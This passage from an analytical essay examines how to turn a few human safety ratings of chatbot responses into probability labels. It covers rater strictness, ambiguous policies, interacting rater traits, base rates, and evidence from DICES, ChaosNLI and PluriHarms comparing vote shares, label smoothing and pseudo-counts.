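Suppose the overall average is 3, the lenient rater averages 2 across all items, and the strict rater averages 4. Their rater effects are −1 and +1, so a 2 from the lenient rater and a 4 from the strict rater both become 3 after adjustment. The maximum-entropy label is then uniform in both cases, and the highest score has a probability of 20%.

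To make this adjustment, the developer needs to know who gave each rating and needs many ratings from each rater. If the variance in strictness between raters equals the variance of the noise in individual ratings, the model should correct for 91% of a rater's apparent difference in strictness after ten ratings, but only 67% after two. Raters should also receive random or overlapping sets of items. Otherwise, a rater who judged the worst responses will look strict, and the adjustment will make the labels understate real harm.

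If the label describes how a population would rate the item, it should account for both strict and lenient raters. The developer should remove the rater effects to estimate the item's severity, then add their variation back when predicting new ratings. If rater effects and noise each have a variance of 1, new ratings will have a standard deviation of 1.41. A label that leaves out the differences between raters will have a standard deviation of 1, which is too narrow.

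Collecting ratings on more items doesn't compensate for having very few raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which three people judged emojis that language models produced for sentences. Differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, and item difficulty for 7.3%. Removing one rater could change which model came first, and even 500,000 sentences wouldn't have made the scores reliable. Tao and colleagues could adjust a model with one rating per item because they drew each rating at random, but when the same three people rate every item, their individual quirks don't average out.

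A rater who seems strict may know more about the harm. Kim and colleagues report that each rater gave the highest scores to categories related to their own disability. A blind rater may score unsafe cooking advice as more harmful because they understand the danger better, and subtracting a rater effect would discard some of that knowledge. But this finding is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical rankings, since four people with different experiences should then have ranked different categories highest. With only four raters, it is hard to know how much weight to give either result.

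### Raters who answer different questions

Another assumption behind a vote share is that every rater judged the same thing. Suppose four out of ten raters call a chatbot's response unsafe, but two of the four were reacting to the user's message. Among the eight who judged the response, the unsafe share is 25%, not 40%. In DICES, where users tried to provoke the chatbot, this mistake will tend to add "unsafe" votes, so collecting more ratings with the same instructions won't correct it.

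When a policy is unclear, the vote share can average over different readings of it. If 10% of people would call a response unsafe under one reading and 70% would under another, and the raters are evenly divided between the two readings, about 40% will vote unsafe, which doesn't match the rate under either reading.

Oesterling and colleagues try to identify such problems by inferring each rater's implicit policy from their ratings. For DICES, a language model first marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. An algorithm then looks for combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater says "unsafe". If none is present, the inferred policy predicts "safe".

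The method was checked on artificial raters. One language model was instructed to treat weapons as safe, and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred policies recovered this difference. On labels from five language models and from the original annotators of two datasets, the policies correctly predicted between 71% and 91% of verdicts.

The researchers then compared the human raters' policies in DICES-350 with one inferred from the specialists' verdicts. They found the misunderstanding and the unclear instruction mentioned earlier, along with a second gap: the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited follow-up questions about harmful topics, and some raters objected when the chatbot asked one. They also found that priorities differed between demographic groups. For example, college-educated raters considered it unsafe for the chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, while raters with less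 education considered it safe.

Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. If raters misunderstood the task, the developer should improve the instructions and replace the affected ratings. If the policy is unclear, someone should clarify it and ask the raters again. If people understand the question and still disagree, the developer should keep their ratings and decide whose views the label represents. Majority voting hides these differences and favours the groups with the most raters. In DICES-350, the majority's inferred policy was closest to those of Generation Z, college-educated, female and white raters, the largest groups in their categories.

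The method finds patterns, but people still have to decide whether each one is a mistake, a reasonable reading of the policy or a difference in values. It also needs many ratings from each person, and few datasets have close to the 350 per rater in DICES-350. A few test conversations in which a user says something hateful and the chatbot gives a plainly harmless reply could catch the most obvious mistake with fewer ratings.

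Where raters agree and disagree can hint at the cause. For each response in the disability study, two raters decided whether it was harmful. They disagreed on 27.2% of responses. Agreement was lowest for pity and for ignoring someone's disability, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues conclude that the guidelines weren't too vague, because raters using them agreed on clear cases. This isn't decisive, since the guidelines could be clear about physical danger and vague about pity.

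A fifth person, who had expertise in testing AI systems but no lived experience of disability, settled the disputes. This person called 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful, bringing the overall harm rate to 23.6%. Giving each disputed response a 50% probability of being harmful would have made the rate 26.4%. The two rates are close, but the final hard labels don't show which responses the raters disagreed about.

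Raters can also agree closely while answering a different question from the one intended. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two groups of people who rated the same summaries. Each group's average ratings were reliable (0.79 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect), yet an AI judge could seem to agree strongly with people or not at all, depending on which group the researchers used. The reliability figures don't show which group, if either, measured what the researchers wanted. To check harm labels for this problem, the developer would need a second panel, recruited or instructed differently, to rate some of the same items.

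### Traits that matter in combination

Developers who want labels for particular groups often know only one average per trait, such as the share of parents who would call a response unsafe. Maximum entropy can combine these averages, but it assumes that traits don't interact.

Suppose half of the population are parents, half have experienced online abuse, and the two traits are unrelated. A response strikes 80% of people with both traits as unsafe, but only 20% of everyone else. The developer knows the group sizes and four averages: 50% for parents, 20% for non-parents, 50% for people who have experienced abuse and 20% for those who haven't. As in the earlier derivations, each independent constraint adds one term to the exponent, so the solution has the form

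log odds of "unsafe" = a + b × parent + c × abuse,

where "parent" and "abuse" are 1 for people with the trait and 0 for others. There is no term for having both traits, because no constraint mentions the combination.

| Group | True share | Maximum-entropy label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 20% | 9% |
| Parents only | 20% | 31% |
| Experienced abuse only | 20% | 31% |
| Both traits | 80% | 69% |

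The labels satisfy every constraint and have the correct overall share, 35%, but all four are wrong by 11 points. Weighting raters by one trait at a time can also give the wrong overall share. Suppose the panel contains equal numbers from the four groups, but in the target population 40% of people have both traits, 40% have neither and 10% have each trait alone. Half of the population still has each trait, so the panel matches it on each trait and the weights change nothing. The weighted panel's share is still 35%, although the population's is 44%.

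Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, tested whether traits interact in harm ratings. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. From these 62,612 versions, an algorithm selected 150 that covered a wide range of harms and values but were concentrated in the middle of the harm scale. The language model had placed 64% of the 150 between 0.4 and 0.6 on that scale, which ran from 0 to 1.

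A hundred people in the US rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. Raters used their own values to judge everything in between. They also answered questions about their background, moral views, empathy and familiarity with AI. The researchers excluded another eight participants who failed attention checks.

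The raters' scores correlated moderately with the language model's intended harm levels (0.59). The raters disagreed most at levels between 0.4 and 0.8. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Prompts involving direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, tended to get higher scores than those involving psychological or social harm.

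Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores when Li and colleagues considered each trait separately. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more tended to give higher scores, while men and people with more education or more liberal views tended to give lower ones. When their model also included combinations of traits, it explained 6.9% of the variation. For example, political differences mattered more among people with more experience of online toxicity.

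This is evidence that traits interact, but it is weaker than one would expect from 15,000 ratings. The model had no term for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effects of that person's traits. There were only 100 people, and the 13 traits in the analysis form 78 possible pairs. If stable differences between people make up a fifth of all the variation, 24 meaningless traits would be expected to explain nearly 5% of the total variation by chance. The final model had 24 terms, so some of the increase is probably due to chance. Testing the model on new raters would show how much.

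The effects of people's traits also depended on the content of the prompts. For instance, sexual orientation, race and political views each affected how strongly people reacted to harm to children, though these effects were all small. A developer can't assume that a group that is stricter about one type of harm will be equally strict about another.

The direct remedy is to constrain the share for each combination of traits, which would correct the labels in the table. But this requires population figures for every combination and enough raters in each, and ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. A common compromise is a Bayesian multilevel model, which Aroyo and colleagues explored for DICES. Such a model makes an estimate for each combination but pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall pattern, so a group doesn't get an extreme label because of two votes.

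A rater's past ratings may be more useful than their traits. When Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. When they gave it the average ratings of all raters instead, the error was about 25 points. But a developer would need to collect those 100 ratings from each rater before predicting their responses to new prompts. The raters would still have to represent the population for their predicted ratings to be turned into a label for it.

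### Items selected because they may be harmful

The last assumption is about how common harm is among the items. Maximizing entropy pulls a label as close to the uniform distribution as the constraints allow, and Laplace's rule does something similar by adding one imaginary rating to each category. Whether this is reasonable depends on how common harm is, and harmful or borderline material is far more common in most safety datasets than in ordinary use.

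Suppose three random raters judge each item in a set, and the developer labels the items with Laplace's rule. The average label should equal the share of all ratings that are "unsafe". The table compares Laplace's rule with a version that splits the two imaginary ratings between "safe" and "unsafe" according to the set's base rate. The first and last sets are invented.

| Set of items | True share of "unsafe" ratings | Average label, uniform starting point | Average label, base-rate starting point |
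|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| DICES-350 | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Evenly balanced test set | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 80% | 68% | 80% |

The pull towards uniform doesn't change the average on the evenly balanced set, so a developer who tested the labels there might conclude that the pull doesn't distort them. The same method would overstate the risk of ordinary conversations more than fourfold and understate the harm in successful jailbreaks. Testing on PluriHarms could be misleading in a similar way because most of its prompts come from the middle of the harm scale. Raters found it easy to judge the six obvious prompts that Li and colleagues added as a check, giving the harmful ones an average of 92 and the harmless ones 7.

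A base-rate reference corrects the average label only if the base rate comes from items like those being labelled. The conversations in DICES-350 can't provide a base rate for ordinary use because they are provocative, and especially because Aroyo and colleagues sampled evenly from those already labelled safe and unsafe. If a developer used the dataset's 33% as the base rate for the ordinary conversations in the table, the average label would be 16%, still three times too high. The developer needs the same kinds of raters who judge the difficult conversations to rate a random sample of real conversations, most of which will be dull and harmless.

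## How labels from few raters compare with large panels

Even if three raters are a random sample of the target population, judge independently and understand the question, three ratings are a very small sample. A natural test of whether maximum entropy helps would be to draw three raters per conversation from DICES, build a maximum-entropy label from their ratings, and compare it with the other raters' ratings of the same conversation. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

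The existing evidence is indirect. Most studies score a model trained on the labels instead of scoring the labels directly. In the most careful experiments, people judge the logic of sentences rather than harm. The methods tested also differ from maximum entropy. Label smoothing, for example, pulls every label towards the uniform distribution but doesn't start from a constraint such as the mean severity.

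### An accidental test on abusive comments

The closest thing to a direct test is in Bisharat and colleagues' study of Instagram comments, each rated by five people. They trained models on majority verdicts, on the distributions of ratings, and on two softened versions of the majority verdict. The first, label smoothing with α = 0.1, gives the majority's severity level a probability of about 93%. The second, SORD, makes each level's probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance in steps from the majority's level. If the majority chose "mild", the SORD label is 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe.

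SORD's labels are maximum-entropy labels, although Bisharat and colleagues don't describe them in terms of entropy. If the developer fixes the expected distance from the majority verdict, the highest-entropy label gives each level a probability proportional to e^(−λd), where d is that level's distance from the majority verdict. SORD sets λ to 1, which assumes that for every comment, ratings are on average about 0.42 steps from the majority's level.

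The table gives the average squared distance between each model's predictions and the raters' distributions on new comments. The last column shows this distance after a 12-parameter adjustment fitted to the ratings.

| Training label | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Label smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| SORD | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Distribution of five ratings | 0.155 | 0.137 |

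Before the adjustment, SORD achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from using the actual ratings. This is a better result for maximum entropy than I expected. But SORD moves 33% to 42% of the probability away from the majority's level, while this version of label smoothing moves only 7%. Much of SORD's advantage over label smoothing may therefore come from softening the labels more.

The dataset also suited maximum-entropy labels. Raters were rarely unanimous, so assuming disagreement everywhere seldom gave a label that was far wrong. The models did worst on the unanimous comments, with distances of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split the raters three to two. Most ordinary chatbot conversations are probably more like the unanimous comments.

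Bisharat and colleagues also hid one rating per comment and tried to predict it. Their models, which had learned from thousands of other comments and saw no ratings of the comment in question, had a Brier score of 0.49. The vote share of the comment's remaining ratings scored 0.61 (lower is better), partly because vote shares from small panels are noisy. When the vote share of n independent ratings is used to predict another rating, its expected Brier score is 1 + 1/n times that of the true distribution. With four ratings, the expected score is therefore 25% worse than the best possible one.

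### Label smoothing against the votes of 100 people

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested whether label smoothing can replace real votes. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes. Kohli trained a language model on 2,179 of the pairs, using hard labels, smoothed labels or the full distribution of votes. Kohli then compared the model's predictions with the votes on 467 other pairs.

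| Training label | Calibration error | Relative entropy | Ranking by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Distribution of 100 votes | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The calibration error compares predicted probabilities with vote shares, not with majority verdicts. The last column shows the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the votes. It is high if the model is more uncertain about the pairs people disagree about.

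Smoothing with α = 0.3 improved calibration about two thirds as much as using the votes did, and it required no additional ratings. But no amount of smoothing improved the ranking, because smoothing assigns the same uncertainty to every pair.

Kohli found the same thing after splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution. Smoothing with α = 0.3 cut the calibration part from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. Training on the votes cut the calibration part to 0.005 and raised resolution to 0.171.

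The model trained on votes also did better than the best smoothed one when tested on votes left out of training. Kohli trained on 80 of the votes per pair and tested against the other 20, to check whether the model had done well only because the test used votes from the same people. The relative entropy was 0.171 for the model trained on votes and 0.212 for the best smoothed one, and the ranking correlations were 0.577 and 0.417. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also reports a lower relative entropy from raters' votes for soft labels (0.356) than for label smoothing (0.473).

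### Clear and disputed items

The averages hide a trade-off that matters more for safety. Kohli divided the test pairs into three equal groups by how much people disagreed about them and calculated the relative entropy for each group.

| Training label | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
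| Distribution of 100 votes | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

On the clearest pairs, even moderate smoothing did worse than hard labels, and heavy smoothing had more than twice the error of the votes. Heavy smoothing did better than the votes on the most disputed pairs, but the gap of 0.024 is small given that results within a group varied by up to 0.034 between training runs.

With α = 0.5 and three categories, the smoothed label puts two thirds of the probability on the majority's category and a sixth on each of the others. This describes the ratings reasonably well when a pair is divisive, but poorly when the answer is obvious. A developer who labels mostly harmless conversations this way would therefore get poor labels for nearly all of them.

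Temperature scaling has a similar limitation because it also applies one adjustment to every item. Tao and colleagues sorted test items by how much raters disagreed and found that the error left after temperature scaling rose steadily with disagreement. On ChaosNLI, this error was between 19% and 25%.

Soft labels help when they show uncertainty on the right items. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Some of the images were computer-made blends of two digits, which already had soft labels from a model. People's most common choice differed from the model's most probable digit on about a third of the blends.

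On blends that people disagreed about, a small neural network trained on the model's soft labels had a relative entropy of 1.61 from the human labels. Training on the new majority verdicts as hard labels reduced this to 0.91, and training on the human soft labels reduced it to 0.48. On blends that people agreed about, majority verdicts and human soft labels did about equally well (0.27 and 0.26), and the model's soft labels again did worse than both. Recognizing digits is much simpler than judging harm, but the result is a useful warning for developers who ask a language model to supply the uncertainty in their labels.

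### Three, ten or a hundred raters

Few developers can afford 100 ratings per item, so Kohli repeated the training with random subsets of the votes. Kohli also ran the experiment on DICES-990, where every conversation has at least 58 ratings. Training on the full panel's votes improved on training with hard labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each smaller number of ratings achieved.

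| Ratings per item | ChaosNLI, relative entropy | ChaosNLI, ranking | DICES-990, relative entropy | DICES-990, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three ratings per conversation seem to be enough to get most of the improvement in probabilities, but not to learn which conversations divide people. Kohli's explanation is that relative entropy depends mainly on the probability of the most common category, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes, while a distribution's entropy also depends on its smaller probabilities.

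The result for DICES is encouraging but hard to interpret. Kohli lists six differences between the dataset and ChaosNLI: the task, the number of categories, the number of items, the pool of raters, the model's lack of relevant earlier training, and the fact that 83.5% of conversations have the same majority verdict. The model trained on hard labels also had a very high relative entropy, 0.323, compared with 0.054 for the model trained on the full panel. Almost any softening might have closed much of that gap. Kohli didn't test label smoothing on DICES, so we can't tell how much of the 90% came from the votes and how much from making an overconfident model less confident.

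The curves also slightly overstate how well labels from small panels perform, because Kohli reduced the number of votes only in the training data. Kohli still used every available vote on a separate set of items to decide which version of each model to keep, and a developer with three ratings per item wouldn't have those extra votes.

### The votes themselves as labels

These percentages are for models, which can average out errors in the labels they learn from. Three votes are much less reliable as the label for a single conversation. Kohli measured this on DICES by comparing labels from a few ratings with the full panel's ratings. The table gives the correlation between the entropy of each label or prediction and the entropy of the full panel's ratings in DICES-990.

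| Ratings per conversation | Vote share | Dawid-Skene label | Model trained on vote shares, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.715 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.736 |

A model that has seen none of a conversation's ratings predicts how much the conversation will divide people better than three of those ratings do. Ten ratings predict it about as well as the model, and 20 predict it better. The 20-rater comparison at the bottom of the table slightly favours the ratings, because those 20 raters make up about a third of the reference panel.

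Asking raters for probabilities may not bring a small panel's entropy much closer to a large panel's. Collins and colleagues collected probabilities from about six people per photograph, and the entropy of the resulting labels had a correlation of 0.596 with the entropy of about 51 people's votes. In ChaosNLI, Kohli found correlations of 0.44 for three ordinary votes and 0.74 for ten.

Because the Dawid-Skene model estimates one true category for each conversation, its labels hardly improve with more ratings. In DICES-350, 98% of these labels gave one category a probability above 99%. With ten ratings per conversation, their relative entropy from the full panel was 4.29, compared with 0.32 for the vote share. The exact figures depend on how one handles zero probabilities, but on a related measure that can't become infinite, the Dawid-Skene labels were still about seven times as far from the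 panel as the vote share was.

This comparison uses the full panel's vote share as the reference, which Kohli acknowledges would be unfair to someone who wants the correct verdict. Kohli may also have swapped the names of the two categories in the fitted model, though this wouldn't affect any of the scores above. According to the model, most conversations are unsafe, and raters recognize unsafe conversations about 80% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time. Well under half of the ratings would then be "safe", but in DICES-350 just over 60% are.

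### Why a few votes understate disagreement

Vote shares from small panels also make people look more united than they are. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, measure disagreement by the chance that two random people choose different categories, 1 − Σp². If every rater gives a usable answer, the average value calculated from the vote shares of n raters is

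(1 − 1/n) × the true value.

Calculating the chance that two raters disagree from a panel's vote shares underestimates it, because this is like drawing two votes from the panel and putting the first one back before drawing the second. With n raters, both draws are the same vote one time in n, which counts as agreement. The calculation therefore gives two thirds of the true disagreement on average with three raters, and 90% with ten. Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) removes the bias.

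Entropy is a concave function, so the average entropy of many small panels is lower than the entropy of their combined votes. If 10% of the population would call a response unsafe, the true entropy is 0.325 nats. A panel of three is unanimous 73% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and splits two to one 27% of the time, which gives 0.637 nats. The average is 0.172 nats, about half the true value.

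The earlier estimate of the maximum-entropy label's error for the ten severity ratings, 0.542 nats, is therefore probably too high, because it used the entropy of the vote shares instead of the population's entropy.

A Bayesian estimate can err in the opposite direction. Suppose 12 raters split 10 to 1 to 1 over three categories. The vote shares have an entropy of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With a prior that treats every distribution as equally likely, the expected entropy after seeing the votes is 0.64. Klugmann and Kondermann show that such estimates can be too high or too low, depending on the population, and that no prior is best for every task.

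### Other ways to turn votes into probabilities

Besides the vote share, there are two common formulas. The first adds a pseudo-count a, a fraction of an imaginary rating, to each of the K categories:

p(k) = (votes for k + a) / (n + Ka).

Statisticians call this Dirichlet smoothing, after the prior distribution that leads to it. Laplace's rule is the version with a = 1. The second formula, the softmax of the counts, makes p(k) proportional to e raised to the number of votes for k. The table gives the probability of "unsafe" for several splits of votes between "unsafe" and "safe".

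| Method | 0–3 | 1–2 | 0–10 | 4–6 | 40–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Pseudo-count of 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.045 | 0.409 | 0.401 |
| Pseudo-count of 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.402 |
| Softmax of counts | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.00005 | 0.119 | 0.000000002 |

Pseudo-counts matter less as ratings accumulate, so the label approaches the population share. The softmax depends only on the difference between the counts, as the hidden-label models do. With two categories, it equals the probability that a category is the true one if every rater is right 73% of the time. It avoids zeros when there are few votes, but it is useless for estimating the population share from a large panel.

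In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier on softmax labels, with one to five ratings per text. It matched the raters slightly better than a classifier trained on majority verdicts, but it was still highly confident about many texts on which the raters had disagreed. Khurana and colleagues suspect that one to five ratings are too few to learn how a crowd would vote.

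Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, compared vote shares, softmax labels and two hidden-label models on four language tasks. No method was best on all four. Softmax labels worked well for judging sentence pairs and finding medical relationships. Vote shares and softmax labels both produced significantly worse classifiers for toxic comments than the hidden-label models did. However, Wright and Augenstein scored the classifiers against a single correct answer per item, which favours methods designed to find one, so their results don't show which labels best describe how people would vote.

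*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question by comparing 14 training methods on six datasets, including hate speech, offensive language and misogyny. Training on vote shares, or on each vote as a separate example, was among the best methods in 89.7% of the combinations of dataset, model and measure. These simple methods usually matched or beat methods designed to optimize the measure used for scoring.

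One of the other methods resembles maximum entropy. It lists a disputed item once under each category that any rater chose, so a five-to-one split has the same effect as a three-to-three split. This is the highest-entropy label if the developer knows only which categories received votes. Kurniawan and colleagues don't list it among the strongest methods, which is unsurprising since it discards the counts. Their study provides little evidence about methods that move labels only partway towards uniform, because none of the 14 methods used pseudo-counts or label smoothing. Most of the datasets also have only three to six ratings per item, so the test labels were as noisy as the training labels.

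### What a pull towards uniform gains and costs

Kohli did test pseudo-counts on ChaosNLI. The table gives the relative entropy between the trained model's predictions and the votes of 100 people.

| Ratings per pair | No pseudo-count | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.145 |

With ten ratings, a pseudo-count of 1/3 did almost as well as using all 100 votes (0.136). According to Kohli, pseudo-counts help because they prevent probabilities near zero for categories that some people choose, which relative entropy heavily penalizes. The gain may be a little smaller than it looks, because this test used only one of Kohli's five starting points for the model. Ten raw votes scored 0.150 in this test but averaged 0.144 over all five starting points.

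With three ratings, a pseudo-count of 1 made the match much worse than raw votes did (0.209 compared with 0.160). The ranking also got worse, from 0.552 to 0.525. The pseudo-count adds three imaginary ratings, which count as much as the three real ones, so half of each label is uniform. When all three raters agree, label smoothing with α = 0.5 gives the same label, and that setting did so badly on clear pairs.

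The strongest pull towards uniform hurts most when there are fewest ratings, even though those labels have the most noise to reduce. A model trained on thousands of items already averages out much of that noise, which is also why one rating per item is enough for temperature scaling. But the pull moves the labels of all clear items in the same direction, so it doesn't average out, and the model learns to predict more disagreement among people than there is.

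When the label is the end product, its noise isn't averaged out, so a stronger pull can be worthwhile. The next table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of a label based on three random raters. The methods in the last two columns each add two imaginary ratings. Laplace's rule divides them equally between "safe" and "unsafe", and the last method divides them according to a base rate of 5% "unsafe".

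| Population share of "unsafe" | Vote share | Laplace's rule | Pull towards 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| 10% | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| 30% | 26 | 18 | 19 |
| 50% | 29 | 17 | 25 |

Laplace's rule is more accurate than the vote share when the true share is between about 12% and 88%, and less accurate outside that range. For a response that only 2% of people would call unsafe, its typical error is two and a half times that of the vote share. After three "safe" votes, the range method would label such a response 50%, which is 48 points too high.

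Pulling labels towards uniform therefore tends to help on items that are likely to be contested, but to hurt on the mostly harmless conversations that make up ordinary use. Pulling towards the base rate works better for those conversations, although it is less accurate on the rare response that does divide people. The choice matters less with ten raters. At a true share of 2%, the typical error is 4 percentage points for the vote share and 9 for Laplace's rule, and at 50% it is 16 and 13.

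A developer can choose between these methods without a large panel, using three ratings per item. The developer builds each label from two of the ratings, measures its log loss on the third, and averages the results over thousands of items. The third rater is as good a sample of the population as the other two, so the method with the lowest average loss best predicts new raters' ratings from two votes. The same procedure could provide the first test of maximum-entropy labels on safety ratings, and the public DICES data would be enough for it.
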